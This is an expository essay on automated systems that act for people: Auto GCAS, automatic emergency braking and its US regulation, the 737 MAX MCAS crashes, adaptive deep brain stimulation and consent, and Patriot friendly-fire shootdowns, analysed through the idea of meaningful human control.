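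A conscious pilot can also overrule the system, using what Defence Blog calls a "pilot override function". Because the recovery stops if the pilot decides against it, the system passes the test that the fixed-time stimulator failed. The unconscious student could not decide anything, so the justification in his case depends on an aim he had held until seconds earlier and had given no sign of abandoning. A doctor similarly treats an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want to live.

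Pilots appear to trust the system for reasons that fit this account. In a 2016 case study of test pilots, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, whether training had shown it to be reliable, and whether it recovered the aircraft much as the pilots would have. In a 2017 survey by Lyons and colleagues, experienced F-16 pilots and novices reported similar trust, but the novices showed more potential for complacency, which is a concern because a pilot who counts on rescue may take less care to avoid needing it.

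In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents in which F-16 pilots fly into the ground. Counting a save requires a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered unaided, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. According to an account published by Air Force Reserve Command, when the student visited the squadron that had tested the system, the squadron's commander recalled two men who had died in 2001 in a jet that lacked it. "They could have been saved", he said.

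### Brakes that act for the driver

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in ordinary cars. When sensors detect an imminent collision, the car brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver has braked too gently. It is far more common than Auto GCAS. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded American institute IIHS, reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary agreement have met their target of fitting it to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles.

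The evidence for automatic emergency braking is correspondingly larger. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, linked carmakers' equipment records to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 American states. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that automatic braking cut crashes in which a car hits the back of another by 49 per cent. The effect grew from 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. The study compared cars on the road rather than running a randomised trial, but a reduction of about half is hard to attribute entirely to other differences between the cars or their drivers.

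Whether automatic braking carries out the driver's own intention depends partly on speed. To stop in time, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, has to start braking *v* ÷ 2*a* seconds before it would hit. If *a* is 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds at 40 kilometres an hour and 1.4 seconds at 80. Swerving 2 metres sideways, at a brisk 5 metres per second squared, takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 40 kilometres an hour, the driver has therefore already lost the chance to swerve when the brakes have to act. At 80, the driver may have another half a second to steer round the obstacle, so the car could interrupt someone who was about to avoid it.

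The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary test vehicle from up to 80 kilometres an hour without the driver's help, and from up to 100 if the driver also brakes. Toyota objected that high test speeds would force the brakes to act earlier, and that no system could predict what the driver in front intended to do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which wrote the rule, rejected such objections as largely speculative in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). But it conceded that it had too little data to say how often cars brake unnecessarily, and it assumed that the rule would not change the rate.

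NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, but the standard is not yet in force. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the carmakers' trade association brought in January 2025 and that the court put on hold the following month. The rule now applies to most cars built from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that date to September 2031, because recent cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks the public for data on false braking, which it could not measure in 2024. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency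 Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

### Drivers who would rather switch it off

Once the standard applies, manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* allows exceptions for police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, towing, and other vehicle systems that would interfere with the braking. In most cases the system must turn back on when the driver next starts the car. Cars built before the deadline can still have a switch, so the proposed delay would also give manufacturers two more years to offer one.

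Volkswagen and the trade association asked NHTSA to permit a switch that turns off automatic braking, and cited records from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where such switches are allowed. Drivers turned the braking off on fewer than 0.005 per cent of more than 12 million trips, and only 0.2 per cent of the cars had it turned off more than ten times. The petitioners concluded that a switch would do little harm. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers differ from European ones and that nobody had shown the figures would apply in the United States.

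The figures support the idea that automatic brakes do what nearly all drivers want, but this weakens the case for banning the switch. If the brakes respect autonomy because drivers share their purpose, the few who disagree on a particular trip seem entitled to turn them off, so a ban needs another justification. The petitioners' examples included racing on a track, driving in a parade and following a cycle race, where drivers deliberately come close to others and a sudden stop might be more dangerous than continuing.

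The best reason to require automatic brakes is that they protect other people as well as the driver. A driver who turns them off also removes protection from the family in the car ahead and the pedestrian at the kerb, and nobody's right to run their own life includes a right to endanger others in this way. The state could therefore require the brakes even if the driver objected, without claiming that the machine is carrying out the driver's plan. But this is an ordinary reason for a traffic law, and it does little to show whether the driver's autonomy can be preserved.

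Other people's safety also counts against automatic brakes when they engage by mistake. A car that stops for an obstacle that isn't there endangers the driver behind, who never chose the system and may have no time to react. The trade association pointed out that one of the pedestrian tests requires a car to respond within 0.35 seconds, and argued that a human driver following it could not react that fast. The American standard limits false braking with two tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and it fails if it brakes much harder than the driver has. NHTSA admits that two tests cannot cover every situation, and it relies on recalls to deal with the rest. So other people's safety can justify the brakes only if they are right often enough, which has to be judged from crash statistics and not from the driver's intentions.

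Pilots have less choice than motorists, because an air force decides what its aircraft carry. It can assume that pilots want to avoid flying into a hillside without asking each of them in advance. But that assumption is only as strong as the evidence for it, and it should give way when a particular person shows otherwise. United Nations Regulation No. 152, which applies to the European cars, for example, lets a driver interrupt emergency braking by a deliberate action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator hard.

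### The Boeing 737 MAX

A takeover can be disastrous even when a system's operators and designers share the same goal. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. Both the pilots and the software's designers wanted to prevent a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

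The software relied on one sensor to measure that angle. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a false reading set off the same software on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. That crew followed Boeing's advice and cut the power to the tail's motor, but at their speed they could not move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again.

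The software's goal of preventing a stall was acceptable, but it acted on a wrong reading of the aircraft's situation and then counteracted the pilots when they resisted. Their twenty attempts to raise the nose were strong evidence that two trained people saw no stall, and the software did not take them into account. The Lion Air crew had several minutes and a switch that would have stopped the motor, but Boeing had not described the software in their manual, so they did not know about it and could not supervise it.

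Auto GCAS can also misread its surroundings, since maps and sensors have errors, but its first rule is to do nothing when it cannot rely on them. Boeing's repair brought the 737 MAX closer to this approach. The revised software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up. American fighters had been flying with Auto GCAS, which puts doing no harm ahead of preventing ground collisions, since 2014, three years before the first 737 MAX carried passengers.

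## Brain implants that adjust themselves

Auto GCAS depends on an assumption about what pilots want, but doctors who implant a brain stimulator can ask the patient, both before the operation and after the device has been running for a while. A person who authorises a machine's actions in advance and later endorses the results might keep their personal autonomy even if nobody examines those actions in between. Medicine is a favourable setting for this proposal because doctors need consent anyway, and the patient who gives it also bears most of the consequences.

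### How a stimulator sets its own current

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. A surgeon implants electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current until someone changes the settings, even though symptoms vary during the day as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. An adaptive stimulator adjusts the current by itself.

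It relies mainly on beta activity, a rhythm in the brain's electrical signals of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. The rhythm tends to be strong when symptoms are bad and weak when medication or stimulation is working. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how clinicians set up a device made by the company Medtronic. They find a usable rhythm in the patient's brain, choose one or two thresholds for its strength, and fix a lowest and a highest current. The device then runs in one of two modes:

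- With a single threshold, the current climbs to the upper limit while the rhythm is above the threshold and drops to the lower limit while it is below. Each change takes 250 milliseconds.
- With two thresholds, the current rises while the rhythm is above the upper one, falls while it is below the lower one, and otherwise stays where it is. The changes are much slower, at 2.5 minutes for an increase and 5 minutes for a decrease.

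The faster mode can therefore change the current in about the time a person needs to tap a screen. Patients could not supervise it even with more time, because they cannot feel their own beta activity and would not know when a change was due. There would also be too many changes to approve. At just one every ten seconds, a patient would have to approve 5,760 in a sixteen-hour day.

People control the range within which the device can adjust the current. Some earlier experimental devices could reduce the current to zero, which occasionally let symptoms return. Stanslaski and colleagues therefore had clinicians set the lower limit at a current that still gave each patient acceptable relief.

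### The main trial of adaptive stimulation

The largest test so far is the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The researchers enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Participants who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order, without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one mode tried that one. Everyone kept a diary of their "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were well controlled, and the researchers counted how many of those hours were free of troublesome involuntary movements. Afterwards, participants could keep their preferred adaptive mode for another ten months.

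The trial would succeed if at least half the participants kept most of the good hours they had on continuous stimulation. In the event, 91 per cent did so with two thresholds and 79 per cent with one. But the researchers chose the cut-off behind these figures after the fact, and a participant could lose almost two good hours a day and still count as a success. The result is therefore good evidence that adaptive stimulation was seldom much worse than continuous stimulation, but weaker evidence that it was better. An exploratory analysis suggested more good hours with two thresholds, and the single-threshold mode used 15 per cent less electrical energy.

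The patients' own choices matter more for autonomy. Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* reports that participants preferred the adaptive device, and 43 of them chose to stay on it. But *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a later review, points out that the analysis left out 33.8 per cent of those enrolled, because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. The 43 were therefore nearly all of the 45 people who got to choose, but only 63 per cent of those enrolled. The researchers did not follow the people who went back to continuous stimulation. Participants also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their hopes for the new device may have affected what they recorded in their diaries.

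Other results are similar but add little certainty. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports on eight patients who also knew which treatment they were getting. Their overall well-being improved, and six chose to stay on the adaptive setting. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describes a related method for patients whose feet suddenly "freeze" as they walk. The method worked about as well as continuous stimulation.

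Regulators have accepted the evidence for adaptive deep brain stimulation. Medtronic (2025) announced approval in the European Union and the United Kingdom in January 2025, and Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease* (2025) reported US approval the following month.

A patient who keeps the device after trying it has endorsed letting it adjust the current, though she hasn't endorsed any particular change and probably has no opinion about individual ones. That seems to be enough to preserve her autonomy. People who hire an accountant and never check the arithmetic still control their money, provided they can judge the results and end the arrangement.

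### Seizures and heart rhythms

Stimulators for epilepsy have less time to act. A responsive stimulator monitors the brain for patterns that mark the beginning of a seizure and delivers a current meant to interrupt it. The patient may notice nothing until it is too late, and may then lose consciousness. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) cites the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert's point that such a device would not ask for the patient's permission each time it acts.

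An implant could instead only warn the patient, who could then take medicine or stop doing anything dangerous. This gives her more control but also makes her responsible for keeping herself safe, and it works only if the warning comes early enough. Richter would let the device act automatically when a decision has to be quick, and let the patient override it when she has the time and information to decide well. He also wants her to be able to switch it off at any time.

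The implantable cardiac defibrillator is a simpler case. It monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill. Someone whose heart has stopped pumping faints within seconds, so she can't be asked for permission. Prior authorisation works well here because the shock acts on her heart and does not change her values. When she wakes up, she can judge the device by the same standards she had when she agreed to it, and if she finds the shocks unbearable, she can ask a doctor to turn them off.

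A person can resent depending on a brain implant and still be perfectly able to decide whether to keep it. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, note that some early users of pacemakers and defibrillators felt dependent on a machine and saw their bodies differently, as some people with brain stimulators do.

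### The Ulysses contract

The philosophical case for prior authorisation often begins with Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax and told them to tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begged to be released. A Ulysses contract is an agreement of this kind, in which a person binds their later self. Applied to a self-adjusting implant, the argument runs:

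1. People have authority over their own future, including times when they will be unable to decide or will decide badly.
2. A competent person who understands a device can use this authority to let it act within stated limits.
3. When the device acts within those limits, it carries out her decision.
4. So she governs what it does, although she examines none of its actions beforehand.

The argument fits Dworkin's view that autonomy is a feature of a person's life over time. It contradicts the claim that a person governs an action only if they examine it just before it takes effect.

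A weak form of the argument is enough for most patients with adaptive stimulators, because they never object to a change in the current and so prior authorisation overrides nobody. A stronger form is needed for Ulysses, who did object, and for the psychiatric contracts described in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, agrees to treatment and detention if signs of mania appear, and staff are expected to enforce the agreement even if the patient resists and is probably still legally competent. Enforcing it then requires a reason why the earlier decision should prevail over the later one.

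Ulysses had good reason to have himself tied to the mast. He knew that the Sirens' song would distort his judgement, that giving in meant death, and that the ship would soon be out of earshot. He also understood what he was agreeing to. But a patient who agrees to treatment for a tremor may not have foreseen a change in her personality, and it is doubtful that her consent covers it.

### What patients say about their implants

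If patients' endorsement afterwards is to carry weight, their own accounts matter. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* reviews 36 papers, and autonomy was central in 20 of them. Many users felt that they had gained control over their lives and become more independent or spontaneous. Others had become more dependent on the technology and on medical support. Some of them were content with that and preferred to leave the device to professionals so that it would work safely.

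Richter quotes two less happy Parkinson's patients from a 2006 study by Schüpbach and colleagues. One said "I feel like a robot" and the other "I feel like an electric doll". He argues that only someone who still has a self to compare with the robot could feel estranged in this way. That is plausible, but the complaint is no less serious, because someone can keep enough of a self to notice that they are losing control.

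*Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* mentions interviews with 18 people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and another set with nine such patients and six who had major depression. The interviewers asked how stimulation had affected their experience, decisions and relationships. The paper focuses on the clinicians, who adjust the settings gradually until the patient is "being moved" in behaviour, emotion and engagement with the world. For these patients, the treatment is partly meant to change motivation.

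These groups are small, and nearly all the patients would have had stimulators with fixed settings, so their reports cannot establish how it feels to live with one that adjusts itself. Researchers who work on adaptive devices expect a difference. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of those interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient saying "A tremor doesn't represent me", but thought mood, anxiety and energy were much closer to a person's "core sense of being".

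### When the implant changes the judge

That researcher's contrast leads to the main objection. A device that alters a patient's mood or motivation also alters the judgment she uses to decide whether she endorses it. If it makes her cheerful about everything, she will be cheerful about the device too, so her approval will be weak evidence that it suits her.

A patient's approval is weaker evidence that a treatment serves her values when the treatment itself can make her approve. Suppose that before hearing from her, her doctor thinks it equally likely that the treatment serves her values and that it does not. If she has a tremor, she might approve of a suitable treatment 90 per cent of the time and an unsuitable one 20 per cent of the time. Her approval then raises the doctor's confidence from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. Now suppose a mood device makes her approve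 95 per cent of the time if it suits her and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Her approval may be just as sincere, but it raises the doctor's confidence only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51 per cent.

Philosophers have tried to define autonomy in a way that accounts for this problem. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review of the psychology and ethics, defines it as identifying with one's desires, as long as this identification does not come mainly from an alienating influence. This rules out the worst cases, but someone still has to decide which influences are alienating, so the regress that troubled Frankfurt's theory becomes a practical question about how much current the implant should deliver.

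Whether an implant that adjusts itself preserves autonomy may depend on which part of the brain it stimulates. Wajnerman Paz (2024), in *Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression*, compares two targets for adaptive devices that treat depression. He argues that stimulating the internal capsule and ventral striatum helps the patient regulate her own motives, while stimulating the subgenual cingulate gyrus changes her motives directly and so replaces that regulation. If he is right, two patients with the same illness could approve of their treatment with equal sincerity, but only the one stimulated at the first target would be governing herself.

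A self-adjusting device adds another problem because it responds to brain activity without information about what is happening in the patient's life. Richter discusses a fictional patient, Cora, who has a stimulator for depression and goes to a funeral. Sadness is the right response, but the device might reduce it as if it were a symptom. Asking her before each adjustment would solve this, but Richter says that doing so several times a day would be impractical.

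Leentjens and colleagues think critics exaggerate how unusual these changes are, since drugs, psychotherapy, divorce and bereavement also change people's feelings. For them, the relevant question is whether patients find a change disruptive or liberating. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to every change of personality, but it doesn't fully answer the objection here, because the judgement of a patient who reports feeling liberated is in doubt.

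### The Dutch patient who had to choose

The best-known case comes from the Netherlands. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received electrodes for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. Stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that let him both move and think clearly.

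His two remaining options were to live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose stimulation and was legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

His stimulator did not adjust itself, but an adaptive one would probably not have solved his problem. An adaptive device varies the current within a range that clinicians consider acceptable, and his doctors could find no acceptable current.

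His choice resembles Ulysses's. Ulysses could have put wax in his own ears too, but he wanted to hear the song, so he accepted being tied up. The Dutch patient wanted to move, and accepted confinement because he knew what mania would do to him. The important difference is that Ulysses needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas the patient's stimulation had no planned end.

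In *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009), the philosopher Walter Glannon compares this man's choice to an advance directive, in which a competent person decides how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. People usually write such directives with dementia in mind, which comes on slowly and cannot be undone, whereas this man would lose his competence as soon as the current came on and could regain it whenever someone turned the current off. Glannon also calls the situation paradoxical, because the patient would use his autonomy to consent to a treatment that took it away.

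Some critics doubt that a man this desperate could choose freely. Glannon replies that neither desperation nor mild depression makes a person incompetent, and that the patient could understand what each option involved. Glannon contrasts the patient with Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end of his life because he wanted to think clearly. Both preferences are reasonable, and it would be odd to call the patient incompetent for not sharing Freud's.

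Still, the patient was not a neutral judge with the stimulation off. He had to compare the misery he was in with a mania he only remembered, and people tend to give more weight to present suffering. It is also unclear what he valued about stimulation. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself with the current on. Richter calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything the patient said.

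The first half of the proposal, consent beforehand, seems to hold in this case. The man was competent and had experienced both states when he chose between them. The second half fails, because his doctors no longer considered him competent to endorse anything once the current was on.

### What might make the consent hold

Glannon proposes that the medical team offer to stop the stimulation at some later time, so that the patient can recover his competence and reconsider. A stricter test would count a treatment as the patient's own only if he endorses it both with and without stimulation. This test works well for most people with Parkinson's disease, who can compare the two states and think clearly in each. The Dutch patient, however, would be bedridden again for every new consultation, and the answer he gave while manic would not count. Glannon adds that if the patient competently refused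 any future reassessment, the doctors would have to respect that too, so a single decision could bind him indefinitely.

The test has the opposite weakness in depression, where the unstimulated state may be the less reliable one. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) considers whether stimulation could restore autonomy that the illness had taken away. A severely depressed person may reject a treatment because she believes she doesn't deserve to get better. If the test requires her to agree both with and without stimulation, a refusal caused by her illness can block its treatment.

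Giving patients a control of their own is simpler. Richter's rule is that people may let a device choose its own strategy as long as they can understand, challenge and interrupt it. Patients today have less power than this. Leentjens and colleagues point out that someone taking pills can stop at once, whereas someone with a brain stimulator depends largely on a doctor for its settings. A switch and a few safe settings would narrow the gap, and would suit people whose judgement the stimulation doesn't impair. But a control is only useful to someone who would use it at the right time, so it wouldn't help a manic patient who feels too good to press it or a patient who is unable to press it during a seizure.

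Other people can notice what the patient misses. Goering, Brown and Klein (2021), in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, apply a relational view of autonomy to implants. They compare the help a device gives to the help disabled people receive from caregivers and family, and describe the user and the device as acting together. They think users should learn to reflect on how a device influences them and to consider what their loved ones observe. For example, a husband who notices that his wife has stopped sleeping and is spending more money may spot a problem weeks before her next appointment.

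The comparison with a caregiver is less convincing for a device that adjusts itself, because a caregiver can explain what she is doing and respond to an objection. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a commentary by Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera, discusses the idea that users sometimes "negotiate and collaborate with their stimulators", and asks how self-adjusting implants might change that relationship. Patients have little left to negotiate if they never change the settings themselves.

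Families and clinicians also have their own interests. A family may prefer a calmer patient to a more independent one, and doctors may judge success by the movements they can measure. The Dutch patient's family might have wanted him lucid while his doctors wanted him mobile, and he might have changed his mind each time the current changed. Consulting everyone would then have produced more information about him, but they would still have had to decide which of his answers to follow.

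## Air defence weapons that fire within seconds

A crew that switches an air defence weapon to automatic mostly puts other people at risk, unlike a patient who accepts a self-adjusting implant and bears most of the risk herself. The friendly pilots the weapon might kill by mistake have not agreed to that risk, so the crew's consent cannot justify letting it fire without anyone's approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people can stay in control of a system, and responsible for what it does, if the system responds to their reasons, even when nobody approves the particular act.

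The American Patriot missile system is a good test of this idea because several inquiries have examined how it killed people on its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### Two ways to fire a Patriot

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. Its computer classifies each object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. He describes two modes:

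- In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it.
- In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

The first mode is called human-in-the-loop and the second, automatic mode human-on-the-loop. Patriot's engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

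That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. The speed premise is true here because the incoming missile's flight time determines how long the crew has to respond.

Patriot also performed well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

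### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking it to identify itself as a friend and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

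The computer had worked as its programmers intended. They had given it very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit showed no warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft that could not identify itself. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had poor information about what else was flying nearby.

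The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had a minute, more than 200 times the driver's reaction time in the earlier example, so they had time to do more than react. They also had the power not to fire, but like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they didn't know enough to use that time or power well.

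### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before another launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a ballistic missile appeared on several Patriot screens. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with one of the batteries involved, reconstructs the scene from unnamed sources in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs writes that this battery's screen showed the missile landing on the battery itself within seconds. An officer at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot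 that they were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusion of US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook White's jet for a missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track that matched no real object. In this account, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the jet. On either account, the agreement between batteries was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake.

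The crew could have pressed a tab on the screen to check whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the interceptors had launched before anyone could read the data. About 100 miles further south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 also changed to a missile on another battery's screen. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they studied the data.

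This comparison suggests that a few more seconds can make supervision possible. It is only one comparison, though, and the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check the sources' memories against a record.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), shows how little basis they had for that trust. A series of tests had shown that the computer misclassified targets, but the Army did not tell crews this in training. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry judged the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

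According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

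Even a well-informed crew might have found it hard to see how often the computer would be wrong, because that depended on what was in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the thirty days of fighting, and nine enemy missiles. Suppose the computer mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce 4.1 false alarms, so the share of missile symbols that marked a friendly aircraft would be

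4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31 per cent.

American batteries fired at eleven targets in 2003, and two of them (18 per cent) were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same computer with the same error rate would have been wrong less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Crews would then have been right to trust the symbol, but with only nine missiles, trusting it was a terrible risk.

More time does not help people who cannot work out what is happening. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

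### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of meaningful human control for weapons like these. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently would have led them to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. They set two conditions:

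- **Tracking.** The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change too. The reasons may lie in a plan that someone made long before the system acts.
- **Tracing.** It has to be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do, and must be someone whom others can fairly hold to account.

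Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Approval is not sufficient either, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls little. In the Tornado case, soldiers decided to launch the missile, but they relied on a classification they could not judge, so their approval added little protection.

The people who sent Patriot to Iraq mainly wanted it to destroy missiles aimed at their troops without destroying their own aircraft. Its behaviour matched the first aim very well and the second badly.

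A fatal mistake should not count as a failure of tracking if nobody could reasonably have prevented it, since otherwise only a perfect system would pass. In the system's defence, the Tornado was not identifying itself, no machine can respond to a fact it cannot detect, and a person looking at the same screen would have been fooled too. But narrower criteria, the missing codes, a flight route that took account of the batteries, or a slightly longer wait might each have saved the Tornado, and people could have arranged all of them beforehand. The failure to track was therefore a failure of the whole arrangement, including the training and the rules for opening fire, and better software alone might not have corrected it.

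The failure is easier to see in the F/A-18 case. Commanders sensibly put the launchers on standby so that somebody would look again before a launch. But the system responded to whether a launcher was ready, not to the commanders' reason for the standby, so the officer's order had the same effect whether he meant "prepare" or "fire".

### Who could answer for the shootdowns

Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

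The findings on the F/A-18 are less consistent. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because he should have stopped the interceptor in flight. He considered this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command wrote in its summary that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but gave no details. Yet its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

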